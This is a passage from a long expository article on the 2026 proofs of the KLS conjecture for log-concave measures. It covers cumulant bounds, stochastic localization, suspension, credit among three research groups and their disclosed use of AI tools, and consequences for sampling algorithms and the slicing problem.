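Λ_m = ∇^m Λ(0).

It has m indices and is symmetric in them. Order 1 is the mean, order 2 the covariance matrix and order 3 the centred third moment. From order 4 on, cumulants differ from centred moments by products of lower-order terms. For a vector X with mean zero, the fourth-order entry with indices i, j, k and l is

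E[X_i X_j X_k X_l] − E[X_i X_j]E[X_k X_l] − E[X_i X_k]E[X_j X_l] − E[X_i X_l]E[X_j X_k].

Because of the logarithm, the cumulants of independent vectors add when the vectors do, and any cumulant that mixes independent variables is zero.

For a unit vector u, let Λ_m(u) be the tensor with m − 1 indices that remains after one index of Λ_m has been contracted with u. The cumulant theorem, Theorem 4.1 in the paper, provides a universal constant K such that

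|Λ_m(u)|² ≤ K^(m−1) · ((m−1)!)²

for every m ≥ 2, every unit vector u and every isotropic log-concave measure in any dimension. The norm is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. At order 2 the left-hand side is exactly 1, and at order 3 it is at most 8, by the bound κ_n ≤ 2√2 from July 2026.

The bound is difficult to prove because Λ_m(u) has so many entries. In dimension 1,000, Λ_4(u) has a billion, and the sum of their squares must stay below a number that does not depend on the dimension. If every index of Λ_m were contracted with u, the theorem would concern only the one-dimensional log-concave variable ⟨X,u⟩, and the bound would be elementary.

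For the standard Gaussian, Λ(z) = |z|²/2, so every cumulant above order 2 is zero. For the centred exponential,

Λ(z) = −z − log(1 − z) = z²/2 + z³/3 + z⁴/4 + …,

and the m-th derivative at zero is m!/m = (m−1)!. A product of n copies of a one-dimensional measure with cumulant c_m has only diagonal entries in Λ_m. The nonzero entries of Λ_m(u) are then u_i·c_m, so its norm is |c_m| for every unit vector u and every n. The table gives c_m for three isotropic examples.

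| Order m | Gaussian | Cube | Centred exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.2 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 6.9 | 120 |
| 8 | 0 | −86.4 | 5,040 |

The exponentials would satisfy the theorem with equality if K were 1, so the factorial growth is the right order. It occurs even for the cube, which is bounded. The Laplace transform of the interval, sinh(√3·z)/(√3·z), is zero at ±iπ/√3. Its logarithm is singular there, so the Taylor series of Λ converges only for |z| < π/√3, about 1.81. Klartag and Lehec observe that all three proofs of the conjecture from October 2026 contain a bound of the form |Λ_m(u)| ≤ (Cm)^m, which has the same type of growth.

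### The process and its average covariance

The proof of the cumulant theorem is an induction on m, and each step runs a stochastic localization from time zero to infinity. By approximation, the starting measure can be assumed to have bounded support. Bizeul and colleagues use Eldan's original process, whose steps depend on the inverse of the covariance A_t of the current measure μ_t. The covariance satisfies

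dA_t = Σ_i H_i dB_i − A_t dt,

where the H_i are third moments of μ_t, rescaled in one index. In Lee and Vempala's simpler version the last term is −A_t² dt, so the average of A_t depends on the average of A_t², which is unknown. Here the equation for the average involves only the average itself, and its solution is

E A_t = e^(−t) · Id

for every isotropic log-concave starting measure. In general A_t is random, but its average is the same as for the Gaussian.

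Eldan had derived this equation for A_t in 2012. The 2012 paper describes the term −A_t dt as a strong drift of the eigenvalues towards zero, "which we will not even use", because the argument there needed only an upper bound on A_t and could drop a negative term. The 2026 proof depends on it. For any fixed unit vector u, it gives

∫₀^∞ E⟨A_t u,u⟩ dt = 1.

With the simpler process this integral is infinite even for the Gaussian, for which A_t = Id/(1 + t).

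As in Letwin's proof, a bound that holds for all isotropic log-concave measures also applies to μ_t at every time, after a linear change of coordinates. To make use of this, fix a unit vector u and define the cumulant energy J_m(t) as the squared norm of Λ_m(u) for the measure μ_t, with each of the m − 1 free indices rescaled by A_t^(−1/2). The vector u itself is not rescaled. If |Λ_m(v)|² ≤ b|v|² for all isotropic log-concave measures and all vectors v, then

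J_m(t) ≤ b · ⟨A_t u,u⟩.

At order 2, J_2(t) = ⟨A_t u,u⟩. At order 3, the constant b is 8, so the time integral of E J_3(t) is at most 8. At time zero, A_t is the identity, and the cumulant theorem has to bound J_m(0).

### How one order controls the next

Let Λ(t,z) be the logarithm of the Laplace transform of μ_t, and let v(z) be its gradient in z minus the barycentre a_t. The rules of stochastic calculus give

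dΛ(t,z) = ⟨A_t^(−1/2) v(z), dB_t⟩ − ½⟨A_t^(−1) v(z), v(z)⟩ dt.

Differentiating m times at z = 0 gives an equation for Λ_m. The random term already contains one derivative of Λ, so it produces the cumulant of order m + 1. The other term is a product of two gradients, and the product rule distributes the m derivatives between them. If one of the gradients receives a single derivative, it becomes A_t, which cancels A_t^(−1) and leaves Λ_m. The result is

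dΛ_m = Λ_{m+1}(·, …, ·, A_t^(−1/2) dB_t) − (m·Λ_m + L_m) dt.

Here L_m is a sum of products of two cumulants whose orders lie between 3 and m − 1 and add up to m + 2. There are no such products for m = 3, so L_3 = 0. For m = 4 there are three, each made of two third-order cumulants.

The cumulant of order m + 1 is thus the coefficient of the noise in the cumulant of order m. Noise makes squares grow on average. For example, the square of a one-dimensional Brownian motion has average t at time t. The noise in Λ_m therefore adds J_{m+1} per unit of time to the squared norm of Λ_m. If the total growth at order m is limited, so is the time integral of J_{m+1}.

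The matrix A_t that rescales the indices is also random, and its fluctuations can offset part of this growth. After accounting for them, Bizeul and colleagues obtain a lower bound on the drift of J_m:

drift of J_m ≥ ½J_{m+1} − Cm²·J_m − 2⟨Λ_m(u), L_m(u)⟩_t.

The subscript t means that the inner product uses the same rescaling as J_m. Their calculation gives m + 1 + 16(m−1)² as the coefficient of J_m, so C = 16 is enough. The 16 comes from the third-order bound. When the noise changes A_t, it changes the rescaling of all m − 1 free indices. The bound of 8 controls the effect on each index, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines them into 8(m−1)², and separating this effect from the useful term J_{m+1} introduces a factor of 2.

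The induction therefore uses the third-order bound at every step as well as at its start. This bound cannot be derived from the process. At order 2, J_2(t) = ⟨A_t u,u⟩, and by the equation for A_t its drift is exactly −J_2, because the fluctuations of the rescaling cancel all of the growth. J_3 does not appear in the drift, so the proof still needs moment measures to bound the third moments.

### Integrating over all time

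Put b_m = K^(m−1) · ((m−1)!)². The induction proves, for every isotropic log-concave measure with bounded support and every unit vector u, that

J_m(0) + ½ ∫₀^∞ E J_{m+1}(t) dt ≤ b_m.

For m = 2 the left-hand side is at most 1 + 4 = 5, so the statement holds if K ≥ 5. For larger m, the statement at order m − 1 gives

∫₀^∞ E J_m(t) dt ≤ 2b_{m−1}.

Integrating the drift inequality up to a time T and taking averages then gives

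J_m(0) + ½ ∫₀^T E J_{m+1} dt ≤ E J_m(T) + Cm² ∫₀^T E J_m dt + 2 ∫₀^T E⟨Λ_m(u), L_m(u)⟩_t dt.

Since E J_m has a finite integral over all time, we can choose arbitrarily late times T at which it is as small as we like, so the term E J_m(T) disappears in the limit. The remaining terms bound the initial value J_m(0) by time integrals. If L_m were zero, this would hold simply because the average of J_m could fall no faster than at the exponential rate Cm², so a large initial value would force a large integral.

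The first two steps can be done with explicit numbers. For m = 3 the coefficient of J_3 is 4 + 64 = 68 and L_3 is zero. Half the integral of E J_4 is therefore at most 68 · 8 = 544, and the integral is at most 1,088. For m = 4 the coefficient is 5 + 144 = 149, which contributes 149 · 1,088 = 162,112. The three products in L_4 add less than 1,600. Hence

|Λ_4(u)|² ≤ 164,000

for every isotropic log-concave measure in every dimension. The exponentials have the value 36, so the constant is far from sharp, but n does not appear in it.

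In general, each product in L_m consists of a cumulant of order a + 1 that contains u and a cumulant of order m − a + 1 that does not, with a between 2 and m − 2. For the factor without u, the induction has already established the bound b_{m−a+1} for all isotropic measures, so it holds for μ_t at every time. For the factor with u, the proof uses the time integral of E J_{a+1}, which is at most 2b_a. The time integral of the squared norm of each product is therefore at most 2·b_a·b_{m−a+1}.

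For each a there are "m − 1 choose a − 1" such products, one for each way of dividing the indices. The factorials in b_a and b_{m−a+1} cancel the denominator of this binomial coefficient:

[(m−1)! / ((a−1)! (m−a)!)] · √(b_a · b_{m−a+1}) = √b_m.

Every value of a contributes the same amount. Since there are m − 3 values, the square root of the time integral of E|L_m(u)|²_t is at most √2 · (m − 3) · √b_m. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines this with the bound on the integral of E J_m, and the result is

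J_m(0) + ½ ∫₀^∞ E J_{m+1} dt ≤ b_m · [ (2C/K) · m²/(m−1)² + (4/√K) · (m−3)/(m−1) ].

The induction step holds if the bracket is at most 1. Bizeul and colleagues choose K to be at least 9C and at least 64, so K = 144 works when C = 16. The first term in the bracket is then at most 1/2 and the second is less than 1/3. The factor m² in the first term is offset by the ratio b_m/b_{m−1} = K(m−1)², which also grows quadratically in m.

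### Why no logarithm enters

In the earlier proofs, the logarithm came from controlling all n eigenvalues of A_t at once. The cumulant induction avoids this because it uses the covariance only through ⟨A_t u,u⟩, for a direction u chosen before the process starts. The average of ⟨A_t u,u⟩ is e^(−t).

A_t can still have a large eigenvalue, but the rescaling in J_m prevents this from invalidating the argument. The inequality J_m(t) ≤ b·⟨A_t u,u⟩ holds for every outcome, however large ‖A_t‖ is. A direction of large variance affects the bound only to the extent that it overlaps with u, and the average already includes that overlap. Occasional large values are also harmless because the induction needs only time integrals of averages, not a bound at any particular time.

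The induction also needs no stopping time, because it doesn't use the strength of the Gaussian factor, only the fact that μ_t remains log-concave.

### Suspension

For a linear function f(x) = ⟨x,v⟩, the Taylor tensor T_d f is Λ_{d+1}(v)/d!. The cumulant theorem therefore gives |T_d f|² ≤ K^d · |v|², and isotropy gives ‖f‖ = |v|, so linear functions satisfy the criterion's hypothesis with R = √K.

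For a general f, the entries of d!·T_d f are mixed cumulants of the random variable f(X) with d coordinates of X. They are entries of the cumulant tensor of the vector (f(X), X) in dimension n + 1. The theorem does not apply to this tensor unless f is affine, because it requires a log-concave distribution and the vector always lies on the graph of f, which is otherwise not convex.

Adding independent noise to f(X) spreads the distribution around the graph. Let η have density (β/2)·e^(−β|s|), which has variance 2/β². The density of (f(X) + η, X) at (s,x) is proportional to

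exp(−V(x) − β|s − f(x)|).

This is log-concave if V + βf and V − βf are both convex. For a regular measure, ∇²V is at least a·Id for some a > 0, so both are convex if β times the largest norm of ∇²f is at most a. But if a is small, β must also be small, and the noise can be much larger than f(X).

Bizeul and colleagues avoid this with a construction they call suspension. Assume that f is smooth with bounded second derivatives, and that f(X) has mean zero, variance 1 and no correlation with the coordinates of X. Take N independent copies X_1, …, X_N of X and form the normalized sum

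F_N = (f(X_1) + … + f(X_N))/√N.

Its variance is 1 for every N, but each copy of f now carries a factor 1/√N. The convexity condition becomes

(β/√N) · sup‖∇²f‖ ≤ a,

which holds for any β once N is large enough. The sum thus becomes less curved in each variable without becoming smaller.

Now let S = (F_N + η)/σ, with σ² = 1 + 2/β². The vector (S, X_1, …, X_N) is isotropic and log-concave in dimension Nn + 1. To find its cumulants with one index at S and the other d among the X's, differentiate the logarithm of its Laplace transform once in the variable that belongs to S. At zero in that variable, the derivative is

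(F_f(z_1) + … + F_f(z_N)) / (σ√N),

where F_f is the tilt average of f and z_i is the variable that belongs to X_i. No term involves two different copies. A mixed cumulant is therefore zero unless all d indices belong to the same copy, and then it is an entry of d!·T_d f/(σ√N). The sum of the squares over all N copies is

N · (d!)² |T_d f|² / (σ²N) = (d!)² |T_d f|² / σ².

The number of copies cancels. The cumulant theorem, applied in dimension Nn + 1 with u in the direction of S, bounds this sum by K^d · (d!)². Hence |T_d f|² ≤ σ²K^d. As β goes to infinity, with N growing as needed, σ decreases to 1, so |T_d f|² ≤ K^d.

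Everything can be computed explicitly for the one-dimensional Gaussian with f(x) = (x² − 1)/√2. Here a = 1 and the second derivative of f is √2, so β = 10 requires N = 200 copies and a measure in dimension 201. The tilt average is F_f(z) = z²/√2, so T_2 f = 1/√2. Each of the 200 nonzero third-order cumulants with one index at S and two among the X's is about 0.099, and their squares sum to 1.96, well below the limit of 8 for third-order cumulants. With a single copy, β could be at most 1/√2, and the noise would have variance 4, four times that of f(X).

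The proof cannot bound N, which depends on f, β and a. Suspension therefore requires a cumulant bound with the same K in every dimension. Before July 2026, the best bound on κ_n was of order √(log n). With that bound, the induction would have given a K that grows like the logarithm of the dimension, so suspension would have given no uniform bound on T_d f.

### The assembled bound

By approximation, the estimate |T_d f|² ≤ K^d · ‖f‖² holds for every square-integrable f that is orthogonal to constants and linear functions. Any other f is the sum of a constant, a linear function ℓ and such a function h. Constants have no Taylor tensors of positive degree, so for d ≥ 2

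|T_d f| ≤ K^(d/2) · (‖ℓ‖ + ‖h‖) ≤ √2 · K^(d/2) · ‖f‖.

Since 2K^d ≤ (2K)^d, the hypothesis of the criterion holds with

R = √(2K).

At degree 1, isotropy gives |T_1 f| ≤ ‖f‖. The criterion then gives C_P(μ) ≤ 2CK for every regular isotropic log-concave measure, where C is the criterion's universal constant.

The last step removes the assumption of regularity. Given any log-concave measure, one can add an independent Gaussian vector of small variance ε in each direction and then multiply the density by e^(−δ|x|²/2). The second derivatives of the new V lie between δ and δ + 1/ε, and after recentring and rescaling the measure is regular and isotropic. The bound on C_P does not depend on δ or ε, so it still holds as both go to zero. This proves that C_P, and therefore ψ_n, is bounded by the same constant in every dimension.

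With K = 144, R is about 17. Li and Zadik's version of the criterion, C_P ≤ 4R², then gives C_P ≤ 1,152, while the product of exponentials has C_P = 4.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan bound the same Taylor tensors without a random process and get much smaller constants. Their proof is also an induction on the degree. At each step they choose the measure and the function together to maximize a quotient with the squared norm of the next Taylor tensor in the numerator. At the maximum, small changes to the measure cannot increase the quotient. They apply this to exponential tilts and multiplication by e^(−s|x|²/2), the same kinds of factor that stochastic localization applies at random.

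The resulting inequality contains a cumulant of one order too high for the induction to control. Varying the function as well gives an identity that bounds this term together with the one below it. For f with ‖f‖ = 1, they obtain

|T_d f|² ≤ 30.25 · 22.3^(d−3) for d ≥ 3.

At d = 3 this is 30.25, while the cumulant induction with K = 144 gives 2 · 144³, or about 6 million. The largest value for the one-dimensional exponential is 6. They use a different argument to pass from these tensors to the Poincaré inequality and get C_P ≤ 25.

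## Three proofs in October 2026: dates, credit and the use of AI

Three groups proved the full conjecture in October 2026. Bizeul and colleagues and the team of Song and Zhang completed separate proofs on the same day. Krishnakumar Balasubramanian and Shiva Kasiviswanathan found a third, with an explicit constant. The exact times below are when each group submitted its paper to the preprint server arXiv.

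| Submitted in 2026 | Paper | Upper bound on ψ_n |
|---|---|---|
| July | Letwin | C(log n)^(1/4) |
| 1 October, 10:43 UTC | Song and Zhang, first version | C · 4^(log* n) |
| 4 October, 19:30 UTC | Bizeul and colleagues | universal constant |
| 4 October, 21:21 UTC | Song and Zhang, second version | universal constant |
| October | Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan | 8.9 |

### From Thursday to Sunday

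Song and Zhang submitted their first version on a Thursday morning. On its usual schedule, arXiv would have released it that evening, US time. Bizeul and colleagues submitted their paper the following Sunday, so unless they had seen the criterion privately, they had less than three days to find and write up the rest of the proof.

Song and Zhang submitted their second version 111 minutes after Bizeul and colleagues submitted their proof. The new version is 140 pages long, and its source file is more than three times the size of the first version's, so they almost certainly had most of it ready before Bizeul and colleagues submitted. They are also unlikely to have seen the other proof on arXiv, which normally holds papers submitted over a weekend until Monday evening, US time. The order of the submissions is therefore not evidence that either group's full proof depended on the other's.

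### Song and Zhang's second version

The abstract of the second version states two results, ψ_n ≤ C and C_P ≤ C′ for all isotropic log-concave measures, where C and C′ are universal constants. It doesn't describe the method, but later papers describe it briefly.

According to Li and Zadik, all three proofs bound the mixed cumulants of every order and then use them to bound C_P. These cumulants are the entries of the Taylor tensors T_d f, up to a factor of d!. Li and Zadik add that Song and Zhang use this approach recursively, whereas Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use it more directly.

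*Convexity, the spectrum of free Laplacians and geometric consequences* (Diez, 2026) proves an analogue of the conjecture in free probability, a theory of random variables that do not commute. Diez describes Song and Zhang's proof as alternating between variance estimates for polynomials and curvature-dependent bounds on the spectral gap. The first version had also combined such estimates and bounds.

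A recursion of this kind gives a constant only if the total loss stays bounded however many rounds there are. Losing a fixed factor in each round, such as 4, is too much. If the k-th round lost a factor of only 1 + 2^(−k), the product of these factors would stay below 2.4.

### A proof with an explicit constant

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proved that C_P ≤ 25 for every isotropic log-concave measure in every dimension. They write that Song and Zhang's first version appeared while they were finishing their manuscript, and they describe the two proofs of 4 October as concurrent with their own. Their earlier iterated-logarithm bound on ψ_n was already much smaller than Song and Zhang's. With constants set to 1 and log* n = 4, theirs is 1.4 and Song and Zhang's is 256.

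They bound the Taylor tensors by maximizing over the measure and the function together, so they cover all functions at once and do not need suspension.

They also replace Song and Zhang's criterion with an argument about integration. Let f be a smooth function, let b be the average of its gradient, and put v = ∇f − b. Write J₀ for the operation that takes a mean-zero gradient field to the function of mean zero with that gradient. Then

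f − E f = ⟨b,x⟩ + J₀v.

Isotropy gives ⟨b,x⟩ the standard deviation |b|, and ‖∇f‖² = |b|² + ‖v‖². If ‖J₀‖ is the largest factor by which J₀ can increase the norm of a field, then

√Var(f) ≤ |b| + ‖J₀‖ · ‖v‖ ≤ √(1 + ‖J₀‖²) · ‖∇f‖

by the triangle and Cauchy–Schwarz inequalities. Hence C_P ≤ 1 + ‖J₀‖². The Poincaré inequality itself gives ‖J₀‖² ≤ C_P, so this reduction costs at most 1. For the centred exponential, ‖J₀‖² is 4 and the reduction gives 5, while the true value of C_P is 4.

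The proof extends J₀ to symmetric tensor fields. A matrix field can be integrated to a gradient field if it is the matrix of second derivatives of some function, and similar conditions apply at higher orders. Let J be integration on mean-zero fields of all orders together. Integrating a constant tensor gives a linear field, and applying J repeatedly to that field gives the Appell polynomials. The bounds on the Taylor tensors therefore limit how fast these fields grow under repeated integration, but the Poincaré inequality requires a bound on J for all fields, including those that do not come from constants.

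To compare the two, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove a version of Bochner's formula for tensor fields. As before, assume that μ is regular, with ∇²V ≥ a·Id for some a > 0. Let D be the gradient, restricted to fields that can be integrated, and D* its adjoint. Their inequality is

‖D*F‖² ≥ ‖∇F‖² + a‖F‖²,

where F consists of the derivatives of a function ψ of some fixed order. If F = ∇ψ, then D*F = −Lψ and the inequality follows from the usual Bochner formula.

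At the next order, the weighted divergence of F = ∇²ψ is −∇(Lψ) − (∇²V)∇ψ, and the second term is generally not a gradient. D* discards the part of the divergence that is not a gradient, which could make ‖D*F‖ too small for the inequality to hold. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that the discarded part is no larger than the contribution from ∇²V − a·Id, so the inequality holds with the same a at every order.

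The rest of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that ‖J‖² > 24, and choose a field g of norm 1 with ‖J*g‖² > 24, where J* is the adjoint of J. Let u_m be the squared norm of (J*)^m g, and let r_m = u_m/u_{m−1} be its growth factor at step m. The comparison inequality gives

r_{m+1} ≥ r_m + a·r_m² − p_m/u_m.

Here p_m measures how strongly (J*)^m g correlates with the linear fields that come from constants. The Taylor bound at degree m + 1 gives p₁ ≤ 2 and p₂ ≤ 30.25, and each later bound is 22.3 times the one before.

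Since r₁ is above 24, the first loss p₁/u₁ is below 2/24, or about 0.083. The second is below 0.053, and the later ones continue to shrink. They add up to less than 1.5, so r_m never falls below 22.5. Therefore u_m grows faster than the bound on p_m, and the losses tend to zero geometrically, while the gain a·r_m² is always at least a · 22.5². The growth factors would eventually increase without limit, which is impossible because none can exceed ‖J‖², and ‖J‖² ≤ 1/a. Hence ‖J‖² ≤ 24 and C_P ≤ 25.

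The number a affects only how many steps it takes to reach the contradiction, so the bound carries over to measures with no positive curvature. The constant 25 is not fully optimized, but it cannot go below 4.

In the November survey *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes*, Power (2026) states the conjecture as a lower bound on the spectral gap, λ₁ ≥ c/‖Cov(μ)‖, and reports the same result with c = 1/25. Since λ₁ = 1/C_P, this corresponds to C_P ≤ 25 for isotropic measures. The comparison ψ_μ² ≤ π·C_P then gives ψ_n ≤ √(25π), or about 8.9.

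### Microsoft's announcement

On 21 October Microsoft Research published *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics*, a blog post by Xinzhi Zhang of its Machine Learning and Optimization group. In the opening paragraphs, Zhang announces that two researchers have proved the conjecture and says the result removes a major obstacle to understanding randomized algorithms. Of the two, these paragraphs name only Zhang and link only Zhang to Microsoft. The other researcher is Zhao Song.

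Zhang gives the previous best result as a July 2026 bound that grows slowly with the dimension, a description that matches Letwin's bound of order (log n)^(1/4). This is a fair starting point for Song and Zhang's work as a whole, since they also wrote the first paper to improve on that bound. But the opening goes straight from the July result to their full proof, without mentioning that Bizeul and colleagues had submitted a proof earlier the same day or that a third proof existed.

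### How the authors used AI

Bizeul and colleagues credit OpenAI's ChatGPT with most of the proofs and mathematical ideas in their paper. They say they mostly worked on understanding the proofs and improving the exposition, except that they suggested the use of suspension. ChatGPT therefore presumably found most of the cumulant induction.

They begin their introduction by remarking that the conjecture "poses little challenge for contemporary AI tools", given the progress of recent decades in understanding convex bodies. Their proof depends on that progress, since it uses Eldan's process of 2012, the third-moment bound of July 2026 and Song and Zhang's criterion. It also depends on suspension, an idea of their own.

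Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan worked with several AI models over many exchanges, and they describe a more even division of labour:

- **The variational argument.** The authors proposed maximizing over the measure and the function together. AI helped them combine the conditions that hold at the maximum, so that they could control the cumulant that the induction had not yet reached. It also helped construct the auxiliary functions in the induction.
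- **The curvature inequality.** The authors suggested splitting the weighted divergence into a part that can be integrated and a correction. AI helped develop the inequality that bounds the correction at every order.
- **Repeated integration.** The authors suggested organizing the integrations through recursive estimates. AI proposed measuring them with Appell polynomials and helped prove the formula that connects the two.

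They say they checked every argument carefully and take full responsibility for the paper. Both work at Amazon but say the research is unrelated to their positions there. Balasubramanian is also at the University of California, Davis.

Song and Zhang do not explain in their abstract how they found their proof. Microsoft lists Zhang's post under both artificial intelligence and mathematics, but this listing does not show what AI contributed to the proof.

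AI also helped other mathematicians study the new proofs. Li and Zadik write that they used AI models to explain the existing proofs and to generate the ideas for proving one proposition in their own reformulation. They developed the main connection with statistical estimation mostly themselves. For the paper as a whole, they used several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 and two of Anthropic's Claude models.

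By October this way of working was already established in the subject, after its use on the sharp thin-shell inequality in July and the proof for unconditional measures in September.

### Who should get the credit

Song and Zhang have a strong claim to credit because they found the criterion for passing from polynomials to all functions. Bizeul and colleagues call this criterion the "crucial step" in their proof and describe their contribution as the final step. Song and Zhang then completed a full proof within two hours of the first.

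Song and Zhang's first version lacked the dimension-free bound on the Taylor tensors that the criterion requires. Bizeul and colleagues were the first to submit this bound, and with it a complete proof. They also proved the criterion in their paper, so it does not depend on Song and Zhang's text for that step. Their earlier work had also contributed, especially Klartag's improved Lichnerowicz inequality and his study of moment measures.

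Their disclosure complicates this claim if credit depends on who had the ideas, because they say that much of what they added to the criterion came from ChatGPT. They still chose the problem, supplied suspension and took responsibility for a proof that other mathematicians could read. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan attribute more of the strategy to themselves, but they also say that AI played a substantial part in several key steps.

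Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's claim to credit rests on their method and their constant, not on being first. They reached a dimension-free bound without the criterion, suspension or stochastic localization, and their constant of 25 is small enough to be useful in explicit estimates. Although their proof uses the same Taylor tensors as the two proofs from 4 October, it is much more than a refinement of those proofs.

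On this record, Song and Zhang proved the conjecture, as Zhang says in the blog post, but they were not the only ones to do so. Bizeul and colleagues submitted the first complete proof, which they built on Song and Zhang's criterion. Li and Zadik and Power both cite the three papers together, without choosing one as the proof.

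## What a constant bound settles and what it leaves open

A constant bound on ψ_n removes a factor from every theorem in which the KLS constant appears. By July 2026 that factor was already as small as (log n)^(1/4), so most of these theorems improve only slightly. Several related problems, including the slicing problem, have solutions that do not use KLS.

### Sampling and volume computation

The ball walk needs about n²ψ_n² steps in an isotropic convex body, up to logarithmic factors, when its starting distribution is fairly close to uniform. An algorithm by Jia, Laddha, Lee and Vempala estimates volume using about n³ψ_n² tests of whether a point lies in the body. *Improved quantum volume estimation with transducers and amortized quantum walks* (2026), which addresses the same problem for quantum computers, cites it alongside an earlier algorithm by Cousins and Vempala that uses about n³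 tests. The earlier algorithm requires a body that is already nearly round. The later algorithm's factor of ψ_n² comes from bringing a general body into isotropic position.

The table gives both costs in dimension 1,000, with unspecified constants and all other logarithmic factors set to 1.

| Bound on ψ_n² | Year | Ball walk | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1995 | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| √n | 2016 | 32 million | 32 billion |
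| log n | 2023 | 6.9 million | 6.9 billion |
| √(log n) | July 2026 | 2.6 million | 2.6 billion |
| constant | October 2026 | 1 million | 1 billion |

The proof of the conjecture therefore improves the guarantee by a factor of 6.9 over the 2023 bound and 2.6 over the July bound. In dimension one million the factors are 13.8 and 3.7. Papers on these algorithms usually leave out powers of log n and mark the omission with a star, as in O*(n³). In that notation the guarantee has not changed since the first polylogarithmic bound on ψ_n in 2022. The walk also mixes no faster than before, because the proof lowers only the number of steps known to be enough for a good sample.

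An explicit constant is more useful when the rest of the analysis is explicit too, as it is for the Langevin diffusion, a random motion that drifts towards regions of high density while Brownian noise perturbs it. Power shows that its chi-squared divergence from the target distribution, the average squared relative error of the density, falls at least as fast as e^(−2t/C_P). With Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's bound C_P ≤ 25, the divergence halves at least once every 8.7 units of time in every dimension. Convergence can still be slow from a poor starting point. If the divergence starts at e^1000, this bound allows about 12,560 units of time before it falls to 0.01.

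The constant also limits what anyone can learn from noisy data. Suppose a statistician observes √t·X plus standard Gaussian noise and wants to estimate f(X). Li and Zadik show that a log-concave measure has C_P ≤ C exactly when, for every f and every t > 0, the mean squared error of the best estimate is at least

Var f(X) / (1 + Ct).

With C = 25 and t = 1/25, at least half the variance of every function f remains unexplained, whatever the dimension.

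Results that used Klartag's bound C_P ≤ C log n can now drop the logarithm. For example, *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends a theorem on how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy data smoothly. For log-concave data in dimension d, its argument loses a factor of log d. The paper removes this factor for products of one-dimensional measures and for strongly log-concave measures, where a dimension-free Poincaré inequality was already available. The constant bound now gives such an inequality for every isotropic log-concave measure, so the factor can be removed for those too.

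### From the Poincaré inequality to slicing

The slicing problem had a solution by the end of 2024, but KLS gives another short proof through an inequality that Ball and Nguyen published in 2012. Let X be isotropic and log-concave, X′ an independent copy of X, and G a standard Gaussian vector. By studying how entropy grows under heat flow, they showed that

Ent((X + X′)/√2) − Ent(X) ≥ (Ent(G) − Ent(X)) / (4(1 + C_P)).

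As in Klartag and Lehec's 2024 proof, log-concavity limits this gain. If X has density ρ and is symmetric about the origin, the density of (X + X′)/√2 at the origin is 2^(n/2)∫ρ². By Jensen's inequality this is at least 2^(n/2)·e^(−Ent(X)). The entropy of a log-concave vector is at most n minus the logarithm of its largest density, so the gain is at most (1 − ½ log 2)n, or about 0.65n. Combining the two estimates gives

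L_μ ≤ e^(2.62(1 + C_P)) / √(2πe)

for the isotropic constant of a symmetric measure. A constant bound on C_P thus gives a constant bound on L_μ. The number is enormous, however, because C_P appears in the exponent. With C_P = 25 it is about 10^29.

In *A note on slicing*, Klartag and Lehec prove that L_K ≤ √(5/π) ≈ 1.26 for every convex body K. Instead of KLS they use only the third-moment bound κ_n ≤ 2√2. Let K be isotropic, so that L_K = |K|^(−1/n), where |K| is the volume, and start Lee and Vempala's version of stochastic localization from the uniform measure on K. The barycentre a_t always lies in K, so its entropy is at most log |K|. It is also a one-to-one function of the tilt vector θ_t, and the matrix of derivatives is A_t. Changing variables gives

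log |K| ≥ Ent(a_t) = Ent(θ_t) + E log det A_t.

θ_t is the sum of tX and an independent Gaussian vector with variance t in each direction, so its entropy is at least (n/2) log(2πet).

The determinant of A_t equals 1 at time zero, and the proof has to show that it does not shrink too fast. The drift of log det A_t is −Tr A_t minus half a sum of squared third moments. The bound on κ_n limits that sum to 8 Tr A_t, so the drift is at least −5 Tr A_t. The average of Tr A_t never exceeds n, and hence

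E log det A_t ≥ −5nt.

Setting t = 1/10 gives the theorem. Unlike earlier proofs, this one uses neither M-ellipsoids nor the closely related reverse Santaló inequality. It also gives a new proof that M-ellipsoids exist, because a uniform bound on L_K implies that e^(Cn) translates of a ball with the same volume as K can cover K. An AI agent found a refinement that lowers the bound to about 1.16, and Klartag and Lehec did the rest of the mathematics.

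The isotropic constant of the simplex tends to 1/e ≈ 0.37 as the dimension grows, and √(5/π) is 3.4 times as large. In a preprint dated 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that no convex body has a larger isotropic constant than the simplex of the same dimension. Klartag points out in *Resolution of Bourgain's Slicing Problem using Guan's Bound* that such a bound would imply Mahler's conjecture for bodies without central symmetry. Under that conjecture, simplices minimize the product of the volumes of a convex body and its polar (dual) body.

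### The Jiang–Lee–Vempala conjecture

By Klartag's central limit theorem, an isotropic log-concave vector X is nearly Gaussian along most fixed directions. Jiang, Lee and Vempala replaced the fixed direction with an independent isotropic log-concave vector Y. They conjectured that the distribution of ⟨X,Y⟩ is within a constant W₂ distance of a Gaussian with variance n. W₂ is the root-mean-square distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Typical values of ⟨X,Y⟩ are of order √n, so a constant distance is a small relative error.

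Liu (2026), in *Stein Kernels and Normal Approximation for Log-Concave Bilinear Forms*, proved this about a month before the proofs of KLS, with W₂² ≤ 20. The argument uses the matrix H from the moment measure of Y. Put Q = ⟨HX,X⟩, which has mean n. Averaging Q over all outcomes with the same value of ⟨X,Y⟩ gives a Stein kernel for ⟨X,Y⟩. For a Gaussian of variance n, the Stein kernel is the constant n, and a known theorem turns the fluctuations of Q into a bound on the distance:

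W₂² ≤ Var(Q)/n.

For fixed Y, Q is a quadratic form in X, so Letwin's theorem bounds its variance by 8 Tr(H²), which is at most 16n on average. The average of Q over X is Tr H, whose variance Liu computes from an exact identity:

Var(Tr H) = Var(|Y|²) − 3E⟨HY,Y⟩ + E Tr(H²).

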